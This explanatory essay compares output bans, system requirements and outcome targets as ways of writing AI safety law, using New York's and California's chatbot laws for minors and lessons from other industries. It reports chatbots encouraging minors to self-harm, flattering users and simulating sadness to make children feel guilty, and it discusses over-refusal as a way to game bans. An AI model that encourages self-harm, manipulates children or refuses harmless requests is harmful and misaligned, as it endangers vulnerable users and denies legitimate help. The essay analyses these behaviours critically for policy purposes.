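# Regulating AI by output category, by system property, or by observed outcome

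## Three ways to write an AI safety rule

AI safety law is meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from hurting people. Much of it now concerns chatbots, programs that compose replies to users from patterns in huge quantities of text. Nobody writes the replies in advance, and the same question can get different answers. A legislature can regulate such a program by forbidding certain replies, by telling the company how to build and test it, or by limiting the harm that people suffer. Similarly, a food law can forbid the sale of a contaminated batch, require hygiene in the factory, or cap the number of people who fall ill.

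An *output ban* forbids a system from producing a specified class of content or behaviour. A *system requirement* obliges a developer to follow specified steps, or the system to have specified properties, whatever it later outputs. An *outcome target* limits how often a harm may occur in real use.

A rule must also specify whom it binds. The *developer* builds the AI model, and the *operator* offers users a service based on it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is both, while a start-up that sells a virtual friend built on another company's model is only an operator.

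American states tried several of these approaches within a few weeks of each other. New York mainly chose the output ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on October 28, 2026, that outlaws a dozen "unsafe" features in chatbots that talk with minors, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). California mainly chose the system requirement. SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, requires operators to assess the risks to children before release and submit to independent audits (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). At least eight other states sued OpenAI over harm already done, filing under their consumer-protection laws in October 2026, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

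### One harm, three clauses

The differences are easiest to see with a single harm, a chatbot encouraging a minor to self-harm. California's SB 1119 is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the bill's authors, describes his death as coming "after coaching by ChatGPT".

The clauses that follow are illustrations. They come from no statute, and the numbers in them are arbitrary.

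> *Illustration, output ban.* An operator shall not send a user under 18 any chatbot message that encourages the user to injure or kill themselves.

A transcript can show that a chatbot has broken a ban on encouraging minors to harm themselves. One message is enough, even if nobody was harmed. The inspector (a regulator, an auditor or a court) has to establish that the message is authentic, that the user was a minor and that the words amount to encouragement. The wording is likely to cause the most trouble. For *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI had clinicians grade chatbot replies on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide as desirable or undesirable, and they agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time. Whether a reply encourages self-harm is a narrower question, and blatant cases presumably produce more agreement, but disputes under a ban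 will mostly concern less obvious cases.

A system requirement might read, "Before offering a new or substantially changed chatbot to users under 18, an operator must test it in at least 1,000 simulated conversations in which a minor talks about self-harm, must fix the faults that appear, and must keep the transcripts and a record of the fixes for five years."

Evidence of compliance with this clause is in the operator's files and in the system itself. Missing transcripts would show a breach, as would a record of corrections that nobody made. An operator that skipped the tests has broken the clause even if its chatbot has never produced harmful output. Running the tests and fixing the faults satisfies the clause, even if the chatbot encourages a child to self-harm the following week.

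> *Illustration, outcome target.* In any calendar year, no more than 1 in 1,000,000 of an operator's users under 18 shall suffer self-harm that the operator's chatbot encouraged.

To show a breach of this clause, the inspector needs a *harm rate*, which is the number of harmful events divided by a stated measure of use, such as conversations, users or, for cars, miles. Companies hold the measure of use. For example, OpenAI's first report on teenage users put their average time on ChatGPT at under 15 minutes a day, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), which relayed the report from Reuters. The number of harmful events is much harder to get, because injuries happen away from the screen and the people who learn of them are families, doctors and coroners. Some teenagers also harm themselves without any chatbot, so someone has to match each injury to a conversation and judge whether the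 conversation contributed. California's law preserves some of the material for that judgement. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed on the basis of conversations with its chatbot must keep the records that indicate self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years.

Under this clause, an operator with three million users under 18 can have three such injuries in a year without breaking the law, but a fourth puts it in breach. A single transcript, however bad, is therefore not enough to show a violation.

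A drafter could avoid part of the difficulty by counting exposures instead of injuries. An exposure is a real conversation in which a minor received an encouraging message. The clause would still be an outcome target because it would limit how often something happens to actual children. Exposures are easier to count because they appear in the operator's own logs, but they are a less direct measure of the injury that the legislature cares about.

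### Sorting the cases in between

Most statutes combine two or all three kinds of rule, and the wording of a clause can make it hard to tell which kind it is. Clauses can usually be classified by what an inspector would examine to decide whether someone has broken the rule. If the inspector would examine a single output, the clause is an output ban. If the inspector would examine the system and its records, it is a system requirement. If the inspector would examine what happened to people, it is an outcome target.

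New York's law, bill S9051B (New York State Senate, *An act to amend the general business law*, 2026), prohibits unsafe "design features", a misleading term because nine of the twelve items on its list describe a feature by the outputs it generates. These include outputs that promote or facilitate self-harm and outputs that encourage a child to keep the conversations secret. An inspector would check such items mostly by reading messages, so under the sorting test, most of the law governs what the chatbot tells a child. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, put more emphasis on design, telling the Associated Press that the law shows states moving on to the underlying design and operation of chatbots.

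One item on the New York list of forbidden outputs is a system requirement. It bars the chatbot from using information about a user's health that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. A reply can use such information without revealing it, so the inspector has to see what the system stores and retrieves.

California's law requires chatbot operators to take "reasonable measures to prevent" a list of things a chatbot might do to a child, the first of which is encouraging self-harm. The list could be mistaken for a set of output bans. A harmful message may prompt an investigation, but any violation would lie in the operator's measures. The bill's sponsors were themselves inconsistent on this point. Their press release describes liability for failing to take reasonable measures and, a few lines later, "prohibitions on harmful outputs".

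An earlier California bill, AB 1064, was closer to the line between regulating outputs and regulating system properties. The bill, which Newsom vetoed, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025). Encouraging self-harm is an output, but the rule applied to the capability, so a company could have broken it on the day of release, before any child had used the chatbot. An inspector would have examined the system to check compliance.

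Test scores cause more confusion than any of these statutes. Suppose a law requires a chatbot to respond properly in 95% of test conversations about self-harm. That law regulates a property of the system, although the percentage makes it look like an outcome target. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports scores of this kind. The institute, part of the watchdog group Common Sense Media, put more than 4,000 prompts to ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals to crisis services that the institute thought were warranted. It also fell below the institute's 95% threshold on three of the five harms that the institute treats as most severe. These are serious findings about the product, but they don't measure injuries to teenagers, because the institute's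 testers supplied the prompts.

The same is true of the scores that developers publish. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a new version of its GPT-5 model gave compliant replies in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Since August 2026, it has also published results on "challenging sensitive-content cases" for users under 18, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

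Such a score can show a regulator how a chatbot handles hard cases, but not how many people it harms. OpenAI estimated in the same October 2025 report that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. By September 2026 the company claimed over a billion weekly users. If the share had stayed the same, that would be about 1.5 million people a week. Multiplying by the 9% of test replies that failed gives 135,000, but this is not an estimate of the number of people harmed. OpenAI picked the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A reply can also fall short of OpenAI's standard without encouraging anyone to do anything. And the 0.15% measures how many users show signs of risk, not how the chatbot replied to them.

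The lawsuits against OpenAI start from outcomes. The states allege that ChatGPT coached users to kill themselves or hurt others, and that it gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI answers that it has built protections for children into the product and will continue to do so. The suits don't set a tolerable rate for such harm. They also rest partly on the claim that OpenAI misled the public into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. Harm plays a narrower role in California's law, which lets a child who suffers actual harm sue only if the operator violated one of the duties the statute lists.

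### What to ask of each rule

Anyone choosing among these rules, or judging an existing one, needs to know whether an outsider can audit it, whether a firm can game it, and whether lawmakers can keep it current.

An *audit* is a check of compliance by someone other than the regulated firm, with stated criteria and access to evidence. A dispute over ChatGPT's alerts to parents shows why access matters. The institute's testers wrote about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating from more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and received no alert. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that a new link can take hours to become active and that most of the tests had probably ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and that none of the test accounts had produced a timely alert. OpenAI presumably has a log of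 when each link became active, which would settle much of the dispute, but testers with ordinary customer accounts don't have it.

*Gaming* means meeting the measured requirement without reducing the harm behind the rule. Under the illustrative output ban, an operator could have its chatbot break off at any mention of self-harm. The chatbot would then avoid forbidden messages by also refusing to help a child in crisis. Such *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, is a common side effect of avoiding forbidden output. Under the system requirement, an operator could train the chatbot on the conversations used in the test. Under the outcome target, the count is the easiest thing to change. The Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts as adults and told ChatGPT that the user was 13. The chatbot acknowledged the age, but the accounts never switched to the teenage version over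 many days of testing. If an operator took its list of minors from such a system, an injury to a child misclassified as an adult would be missing from the figures, even if no one meant to hide it.

A rule is current if it still addresses the harm after the technology and its users have changed. Tests can become outdated quickly. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 77% on OpenAI's set of self-harm conversations and the October version scored 91%, so GPT-5 would have gone from failing a statutory pass mark of 90% to meeting it in under three months. Lists of forbidden outputs need additions as chatbots start to behave in new ways, and New York lets its attorney general make some of these by regulation. An outcome target needs no such list, since an injury counts whatever the chatbot said to cause it, but the evidence arrives late. Fortune noted that all the incidents in the eight states'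 complaints may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI released the teenage version. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current product is any less dangerous, but their record of past injuries cannot show whether it is.

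## Choosing what the rule attaches to

Scholars of regulation studied the choice between kinds of rule long before chatbots existed, mostly in factories, food plants and pipelines. Much of their advice depends on what a regulator can afford to find out.

### Similar firms and measurable results

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sorted rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in. A technology-based rule requires particular equipment or actions, a performance-based rule sets a result that the firm must reach or avoid, and a management-based rule requires the firm to study its own risks and plan how to control them. The results they mean are effects on society, such as pollution or illness, whereas a chatbot's message is only a step towards such an effect.

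Coglianese and Lazer argue that the best kind of rule depends on two conditions. The first is how cheaply the government can measure the results, or something that tracks them closely. Carbon dioxide is an easy case because a regulator can calculate a plant's emissions from what goes into it. When measurement is cheap, a performance-based rule is workable and lets each firm look for the least costly way to comply. The second condition is how similar the regulated firms are, both to one another and from year to year. If the firms are alike and their technology is stable, the regulator can find one good precaution and prescribe it to all of them. When the regulator can neither measure results cheaply nor prescribe one precaution for every firm, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for requiring firms to plan.

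Meat processing is one example. American inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which detects bacteria poorly, and food plants differ too much for one set of procedures to suit them all. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules that require each plant to list the hazards at every stage, identify the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point and plan what to do when a reading goes over the limit. The plant chooses the limits and methods, and inspectors may read its records and take their own samples.

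The weakness of this approach is that writing a plan costs a firm less than carrying it out. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but doesn't require them to follow the plan or show it to the public. They expect firms not to carry out costly plans unless the regulator can make them.

An outcome target for AI works only if someone can count the harm. A system requirement that prescribes a particular test or safeguard works only if firms are similar enough for it to suit them all. If it prescribes a risk plan instead, the regulator must be able to tell a good plan from a bad one. An output ban uses the forbidden message as a proxy for the harm, so how closely the two are linked limits how well the ban can work.

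### Means or ends, narrow or broad

*Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in the US National Academies' 2018 study of pipeline and offshore oil safety, adds a second distinction. Besides commanding either a means or an end, a rule can be narrow, aimed at one cause of a harm, or broad, aimed at the harm itself. American car law has both kinds. Hundreds of federal safety standards each deal with one contributor to crashes or injuries, such as braking or lighting. The fuel economy rule is broader, setting an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet and leaving weight and engine size to the manufacturer.

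The three kinds of AI rule do not line up neatly with the four boxes.

| Type of rule | Example from the National Academies | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow means | Install a particular type of valve | System requirement: run a stated test before release |
| Narrow end | Show that an electrical component passes a shock test | Output ban; system requirement with a pass mark; outcome target that counts exposures |
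| Broad means | Set up and carry out a safety management programme | System requirement: assess and control the risks to children |
| Broad end | Avoid a transport accident | Outcome target that counts injuries |

System requirements appear in three of the four boxes, so deciding to "regulate the system" still leaves a legislature with most of the choice to make. The broad ends in the study are mainly general duties and liability for damage. These penalize harm without setting a tolerable level, so a numerical limit on injuries is unusual even outside AI. The usual labels don't help much, since some professionals call a required safety programme "performance-based" and others use the same term for an emissions limit.

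Regulators seldom use one type of rule for a whole industry. According to the National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, from the same study, they almost always split a harm into its causes and choose a rule for each. In the case of pipelines, engineers understand the external corrosion of steel pipe well, so American and Canadian regulators require a specific protection, usually a low-voltage current applied to the pipe. To prevent bursts from excess pressure, the American regulator supplies a formula for the maximum safe pressure and lets the designer choose the steel and the wall thickness. Damage from digging depends on who lives and works near the pipe, so each operator has to write its own prevention programme, as well as joining a service that people call before they dig.

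Firm size matters too. When the American regulator extended its management requirements to local gas distribution, many small utilities complained that they had too few engineers to meet them and preferred direct instructions. A start-up that sells an AI companion may well prefer direct instructions too.

### The case for required risk management

In *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum later applied this thinking to AI. They argue that AI varies in its designs, its uses and the problems it creates. Developers combine different architectures, data and training methods, and small changes can have unforeseeable effects. One model may draft contracts, suggest recipes and keep a lonely person company, and the problems vary with the uses. A regulator who wanted to prescribe the right design would have to foresee all this, when even developers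 are often surprised by what their models can do.

A performance standard does not dictate a system's design, but the regulator must still name the problem in advance and have a way to test for it. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a restaurant that uses a model to take orders. A regulator could easily write a standard for accurate orders, but it would not cover the same model answering questions about allergens, where a wrong answer could kill someone. They conclude that performance standards may be infeasible in many if not most cases. Liability has a place, but it applies only after the harm and depends on proof of cause. That leaves management-based regulation, which they call arguably the only strategy equipped for such varied uses.

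Coglianese and Crum acknowledge in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) that the argument is much weaker for a system that does one job. They would still expect an AI-assisted braking system to pass the same test as any other brakes. They also accept performance standards for a narrow tool built on a general model, such as one that checks legal citations. So the argument depends on the variety of tasks a system is used for, regardless of what else its underlying model could do.

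A specific rule can be appropriate even for a general chatbot. *Leashes, not guardrails* suggests that a law might require a chatbot to respond to a request for self-harm instructions with information about a crisis line. Legislatures usually start from a harm like this one. An inspector can check a transcript for encouragement of self-harm without considering the model's other uses, such as writing recipes. AI's variety is a reason not to try to cover all its risks with a list of specific rules, but a rule about one well-described harm can still make sense.

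Coglianese and Lazer's condition about similar firms has two parts, that the firms resemble one another and that they are stable over time. The developers of the leading chatbots arguably resemble one another more than food plants do, since they all train the same broad type of neural network on huge quantities of text. But they aren't stable, so a prescribed test that suits all of them this year could suit none of them next year.

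Measurement is still necessary when a rule requires firms to manage risk. Coglianese and Crum want firms to set their own internal "performance standards", because firms are better placed to see how people use their products and to monitor the problems. The firm would then do the measuring, which has an advantage because it holds the conversation logs. But the firm would also choose what to count and what level to accept, and it has a reason to choose leniently. An auditor can establish that a plan exists and that staff follow it. To learn whether the plan reduces harm, the auditor needs the firm's figures and an independent way to check them.

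The evidence from other industries supports both the remedy and this reservation. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found less foodborne illness after the meat-plant rules and less toxic air pollution in states with planning laws. Researchers could make these comparisons because they had figures on illness and pollution. Such figures hardly exist for rare disasters, and the National Academies acknowledge that the effect of management rules on catastrophic risk is difficult to establish. In *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, May (2007) found shortfalls in accountability in building, food and nuclear safety where governments had moved from prescribing actions to regulating systems or results. He warned that such regimes can allow subtle forms of capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry.

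### Facebook's advice on targets

If a law does set a number, firms will focus on meeting it. Coglianese describes the consequences in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*. Some firms cheat, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions. Others comply in a way that creates new problems. American regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open, and manufacturers produced caps that many adults could not open either. Some of those adults then left the bottle open, which put children at greater risk, and it took years before the standard also tested whether adults could open the caps. A rule that counted only a chatbot's harmful replies would encourage a similar mistake, because a firm could improve its count by making the chatbot refuse harmless requests.

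Facebook gave lawmakers a similar warning in *Charting a Way Forward*, a February 2020 white paper by Monika Bickert, its head of content policy. The paper concerned users' posts rather than AI, but it discussed much the same three options. Governments could require systems and procedures, such as channels for reporting content and regular publication of enforcement data. They could set performance targets, such as a maximum *prevalence* (the share of content views that are views of rule-breaking content) or a maximum time for responding to reports. Or they could define the content that companies must restrict. A limit on prevalence is an outcome target, but a limit on response times is a numerical system requirement, because an inspector would check it in the company's records of how it handles reports.

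Bickert worried that targets could create perverse incentives. A company could improve its figures by defining harmful content more narrowly, making it harder for users to report posts, or no longer looking for unreported violations. For example, a 24-hour deadline for removing reported hate speech could lead a company to move staff from searching for hate speech to answering reports.

Facebook had a commercial interest in this advice. It already ran reporting channels and published enforcement figures, so a law requiring them would have cost it little, while a binding target could have exposed it to penalties. Its warnings are still plausible, given the record in other industries. But a company can lower its prevalence by redefining harmful content only if the law counts breaches of the company's own policies. A legislature can instead write the definition itself and have outsiders draw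 the sample of views, though Facebook might have liked that less.

### Broad principles or specific rules

Whatever a rule attaches to, its drafter must also decide how precise to make it. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) gives an example from the railways. A rule may require that vegetation beside the track not become a fire hazard, or that it stay at least three feet from the track. Both versions specify a result and let the railway choose the method. Only the three-foot version lets an inspector check compliance with a tape measure, but it may also prohibit harmless plants.

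*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares principles with specific rules for regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Its example of a principle is that such systems should be safe and secure. A specific rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they can become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, and they suit a regulator who doesn't yet know which behaviour would best serve the regulation's purpose.

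They recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers comply, and building up the regulators' capacity urgently. The law should probably become more specific over time. This advice rests on seven assumptions, which they set out openly:

- The risks are poorly understood and change fast.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
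- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

Anyone who rejects these assumptions, they accept, might prefer more specific rules.

The last assumption suits a large developer better than a small operator, as the gas utilities' complaints suggest. A more serious problem arises when developers have the wrong incentives and regulators lack expertise, because a developer can then interpret "safe and secure" in its own favour and no regulator is able to object. Close oversight and greater regulatory capacity are meant to prevent this, but they are expensive, and a legislature can easily pass the principles without them.

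### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's building law shows what can happen in that case. The Building Act, fully in force from January 1993, replaced a tangle of detailed local rules with a national code of required results, partly to cut costs and let builders innovate. On moisture, the code's objective was to protect people from illness or injury that could result from water entering the building. A builder could follow an officially approved solution or propose an alternative. To allow an alternative, the local council or a private certifier had to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that it would perform as the code required. (Some proposals for AI would similarly give supervision to licensed private regulators.)

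Builders took up a Mediterranean style with flush plaster walls and often no eaves. The cladding typically had no cavity behind it to drain water, and the timber frame was untreated, so water that got in could rot the house from inside. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen 2012) explains that the industry adopted the cladding and the untreated timber at different times and for different reasons. Each change removed a protection against water damage, and nobody foresaw the combined effect. The paper cites estimates of 22,000 to 89,000 affected homes and a liability of NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 dollars.

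The existing checks were weak. The official inquiry's *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) found that inspectors had no measurable criteria for moisture and durability, although most other parts of the code supplied them. Councils and certifiers often accepted product appraisals and producers' statements without further scrutiny. The threat of lawsuits did not make up for this. By the time owners sued, many of the builders' companies no longer existed, and councils paid most of the bill.

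George Hawkins, the minister responsible, took some comfort from the inquiry. According to Scoop's *Building report 'sobering' says Minister* (2002), he stressed that no building constructed in compliance with the code had yet leaked, and that the problem lay more in determining when a building complied. The first claim is close to true by definition under a code that states goals, because a house rotting from rainwater has not met them. It didn't help inspectors, who had to decide whether a house complied before it had been exposed to rain.

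People who studied the affair still disagree about whether the goals were a mistake. Hunn and colleagues considered the Act fundamentally sound, and their interviewees generally did not want the old prescriptions back. Zuccollo and Hensen cite Brent Layton's rough calculation that the net cost was about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991 values. A productivity gain of 1.8% a year would have offset it, though the calculation doesn't establish that the gain occurred. But Hunn and colleagues also noted that large housing companies generally avoided the leaks by using tried and tested designs, so a known precaution was available for ordinary houses. The government made the Act more prescriptive in 2004, but this did not end the problem. *Weathertightness*, published by BRANZ, the research body whose appraisals councils had relied on, reports that several recent studies found leaks in houses less than ten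 years old.

The moisture clause corresponds to a system requirement in AI regulation, because an inspector had to judge the building itself. An AI law that requires "reasonable measures" or a "safe" system depends on a similar judgement. Unless someone develops criteria and inspects systems against them, the first reliable evidence that a system falls short will be the harm it causes.

### Five questions for the drafter

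The theory and the cases suggest five questions to ask about a harm before choosing a rule.

1. **Can society afford to learn from failures?** If a single failure could be catastrophic, the main rule has to work before release.
2. **Can an inspector recognise the harm, or a close precursor, in one output?** If so, an output ban is workable.
3. **Can someone outside the firm count the harm in real use, soon enough to act on the count?** An outcome target depends on this.
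4. **Is there a known precaution that suits every firm and is likely to last?** If there is, the law can prescribe it. Otherwise, the law should require each firm to assess and control the risk itself.
5. **Who will check, with what skill and access, and who pays if the check fails?** If the law provides no capable checker, a broad goal is a poor choice.

In the case of self-harm advice from chatbots, every death is grave, but dangerous conversations are frequent enough for regulators to learn from them and correct the rule. An inspector can recognise blatant encouragement or instructions in a single message. Less obvious replies are harder to judge, as the limited agreement among OpenAI's clinicians suggests, so a ban should cover only the blatant ones and leave the rest to other rules. Injuries are difficult to count for the reasons already given, but anyone with access to the logs can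 count exposures.

Referral to a crisis service is also a known precaution. It suits large and small operators alike, and an outsider can test for it with an ordinary account, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did with ChatGPT. No standard remedy exists for a chatbot that gradually encourages despair over weeks of conversation, so that risk calls for a risk plan and an auditor who can read real conversations under privacy safeguards. A sensible first law would therefore combine a narrow ban, a compulsory referral and a duty to manage the remaining risk. The legislature could add a limit on the number of exposures once outsiders can verify it.

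Learning from failures is unacceptable when AI could help with a weapon that could kill thousands. An outcome target would also reveal very little, because years could pass without an attack whether the model was safe or was dangerous but had not yet been used by a capable attacker. Coglianese and colleagues report the same difficulty with nuclear accidents and oil tanker spills, where regulators have to rely on predictions of performance. They add that a regulator may then prescribe the prediction method in detail, which removes much of the flexibility. Tests for dangerous capabilities will probably lose flexibility in the same way, because a pass means little until the law or the regulator settles which test counts.

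An output ban has some use here. A specialist could recognise a complete set of instructions for building a weapon, so the regulator could punish a developer whose model gave them out, even if nobody built the weapon. But a user can spread a request over many innocent-looking questions, and by the time an inspector reads the answers, the user already has them. The main rule should apply to the system and require developers to assess before release whether a model could give such help, and to withhold the model until adequate safeguards are in place. Many of the relevant safety practices are still new, so the law should prescribe only the best established, such as protecting the model against theft, and require a risk plan for the rest.

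Few companies build frontier models, so checking them is more manageable than checking thousands of small operators. The inspectors need to understand both weapons and AI, and they need to act before any harm occurs, because no company could pay for damage on that scale. The duty should fall mainly on the developer, because an operator that rents access to a model usually can't examine how it was trained or remove a dangerous capability from it.

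## Forbidding kinds of output

To forbid a kind of output, a legislature has to define it and decide whether context or intent matters, whether a single instance is a breach, what the firm must have known, and which products are exempt. New York's S9051B is a useful example because its twelve prohibitions vary widely in precision.

### The text New York enacted

The bill went through several versions, and some published criticism concerns wording that was later dropped. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* identifies the bill Governor Hochul signed as S9051B. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) reports that the Senate's website lists the same version as chapter 368. The enacted text is therefore version B, printed as New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026).

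The versions of the bill differ in what they ban and who can enforce them. The Business Council, a business lobby, objected to a ban on first-person pronouns and a right for injured users to sue for punitive damages in its memo opposing the bill, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026). Version B contains neither, and only the attorney general can enforce it. The previous text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--A* (2026), also banned outputs that promote "substantial physical harm to others". Version B dropped those words, so a chatbot that urged a 15-year-old to attack a classmate would not breach the clause on self-harm. Gluck and Fryc (2026) note in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* that bans of this type often cover harm to others.

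Version B takes effect on January 1, 2027, though Bot Mutiny saw a news report that gave June 1 and could not reconcile the two dates. The wording may also change, since New York governors can use "chapter amendments" to revise a law after the legislature adjourns, as MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* explains.

### Defining the class

The left column below paraphrases the statute's twelve clauses in order. The right column gives a judgement about evidence, which the statute does not address.

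| Forbidden output or feature | Can a transcript settle it? |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions | Usually |
| Stating or implying a relationship with the user, or authority over them | Yes if stated, often not if implied |
| Presenting personal opinions or making emotional appeals | Partly, since "I think" may be only a turn of phrase |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Rarely |
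| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | Usually, if it includes the user's own messages |
| Using personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago | Rarely, because the inspector needs the system's records |
| Deceiving minors about the chatbot's being a machine without feelings | Usually |
| Other features that the attorney general adds by regulation | Depends on the regulation |
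| Endorsing, promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | In blatant cases |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | Usually |
| Optimizing engagement at the expense of the safety guardrails | No, because the inspector has to know what the guardrails are |
| Sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | Usually |

Version B defines a few of these terms. It takes its definition of "sexually explicit conduct" from federal criminal law. An output is deceptive if it has the capacity or tendency to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones, so the attorney general does not have to prove that any child believed it. But the law leaves flattery, sycophancy, personal opinion and emotional appeal undefined. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that this raises questions about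 "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", as ABC News reported. The Business Council had already called the engagement clause vague and circular.

The clauses on secrecy and flattery show how much depends on how the banned output is defined. Suppose a chatbot writes to a 14-year-old, "Don't tell your parents about our talks." An inspector with an authentic transcript and proof of the user's age needs little else to show a violation. A literal reading could also prohibit a harmless message, such as a suggestion to hide a chat about Mum's surprise party from her. Such disputes should be rare, and a sentence in the attorney general's guidance could deal with them.

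Flattery is hard to identify from the output alone, because whether praise is flattery depends largely on whether the user deserves it. To judge "Your essay is excellent", an inspector would have to grade the essay. Popular AI (2026), in *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, asks whether "That's a smart question" would be illegal and finds no direct answer in the law's text. The Future of Privacy Forum's example is a chatbot that tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that", according to Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*.

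Sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear, is harder still to identify, because a reply that agrees with the user may be right. A tester can ask the chatbot the same question twice, posing as users with opposite opinions, and check whether it agrees with both. One such pair proves little, so the tester needs many. A rule based on this test would be a system requirement with a pass mark, and New York probably should have written it as one.

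According to Popular AI, an earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety. That wording would have exempted most praise for homework, but it would not have made the clause much easier to apply, because an inspector would still have had to determine whether the flattery took priority over safety.

### Context and intent

The same words can be dangerous in one conversation and helpful in another. Information about an overdose facilitates suicide if the child has just talked about wanting to die, but it may save a life if the child's little brother has swallowed some pills. The word "facilitate" gives a court some room to distinguish the two cases, but other clauses leave less. Read literally, the ban on suggesting that the chatbot is a human "real or fictional individual" would stop it from playing Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson, even at the pupil's request.

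The memory clause has the most awkward consequence. In another Future of Privacy Forum example, which Brinsa relays, a child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The law may bar the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn the child. A drafter could fix this with an exception for information needed to prevent physical harm.

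A chatbot has no intentions that a court could examine, so any intent requirement would have to apply to the operator. Version B does not require intent. The Business Council objected that this is strict liability (liability without fault) and that a chatbot could break the law even if it announced at every turn that it was an AI. The Council wanted liability only where deception had occurred.

That would remove much of the law's purpose. The sponsor's memo, as Brinsa describes it, addressed chatbots that simulate sadness when young users lose interest, so that the child feels guilty about leaving. A child can know that the chatbot is software and still feel guilty. The operator's intent would also be hard to prove, because training can produce such messages without anyone planning them.

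California takes a middle course by requiring reasonable care from operators. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, contrasts New York's outright prohibitions with the "reasonable measures" required by other states' companion laws. The reasonable-care standard is fairer to operators, but it turns a ban on outputs into a requirement on the system.

### One message or a pattern

Version B defines an unsafe feature as a "design feature" that generates a forbidden output "at any point" during an interaction. "At any point" suggests that one message is enough, but operators could argue that a stray message is a malfunction, not a "design feature". According to Brinsa, the Future of Privacy Forum identified this uncertainty. Brinsa advises companies not to assume that a generally well-behaved chatbot is safe from liability.

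The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. The attorney general may seek up to $25,000 for each violation, but the law doesn't define the term. If a chatbot sends one forbidden message to each of 1,000 children, the maximum is $25 million if each message is a violation, but $25,000 if the faulty feature counts as a single violation. A court can also order the operator to stop, pay damages and give up its profits. It can order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on them, which for some firms would be worse than the fine. The Business Council complained that the bill gave operators no chance to correct an inadvertent breach before facing penalties, and version B doesn't add one.

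Since a chatbot's replies vary, no operator can promise that a forbidden message will never appear. A chatbot that sends minors 50 million messages a day and gets one in a million wrong would send 50 forbidden messages a day. If each counted as a separate violation, the penalties could reach $1.25 million a day. The operator would have almost no way to comply except to withdraw from the market or keep minors out.

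A ban on patterns avoids this, but the inspector needs a sample of conversations large enough to show the pattern, and a single appalling message may go unpunished. For the worst outputs, such as explicit encouragement of suicide, one instance should probably be enough to open an investigation and require a correction. Large penalties could be kept for operators that fail to correct the fault, or whose chatbots repeat it often. New York's attorney general could follow such a policy without a change to the law, since the $25,000 penalty is a maximum, but operators would have to trust the attorney general to show restraint.

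### What the operator must know

The law protects a "covered minor", defined as a user who the operator has "actual knowledge" is under 18. An operator may provide the forbidden features only if the user is not a covered minor and the operator has used a permitted method to establish this. Operators therefore can't avoid the restrictions by not asking users' ages, as the definition alone would allow, and every user in New York gets the restricted version until they pass an age check.

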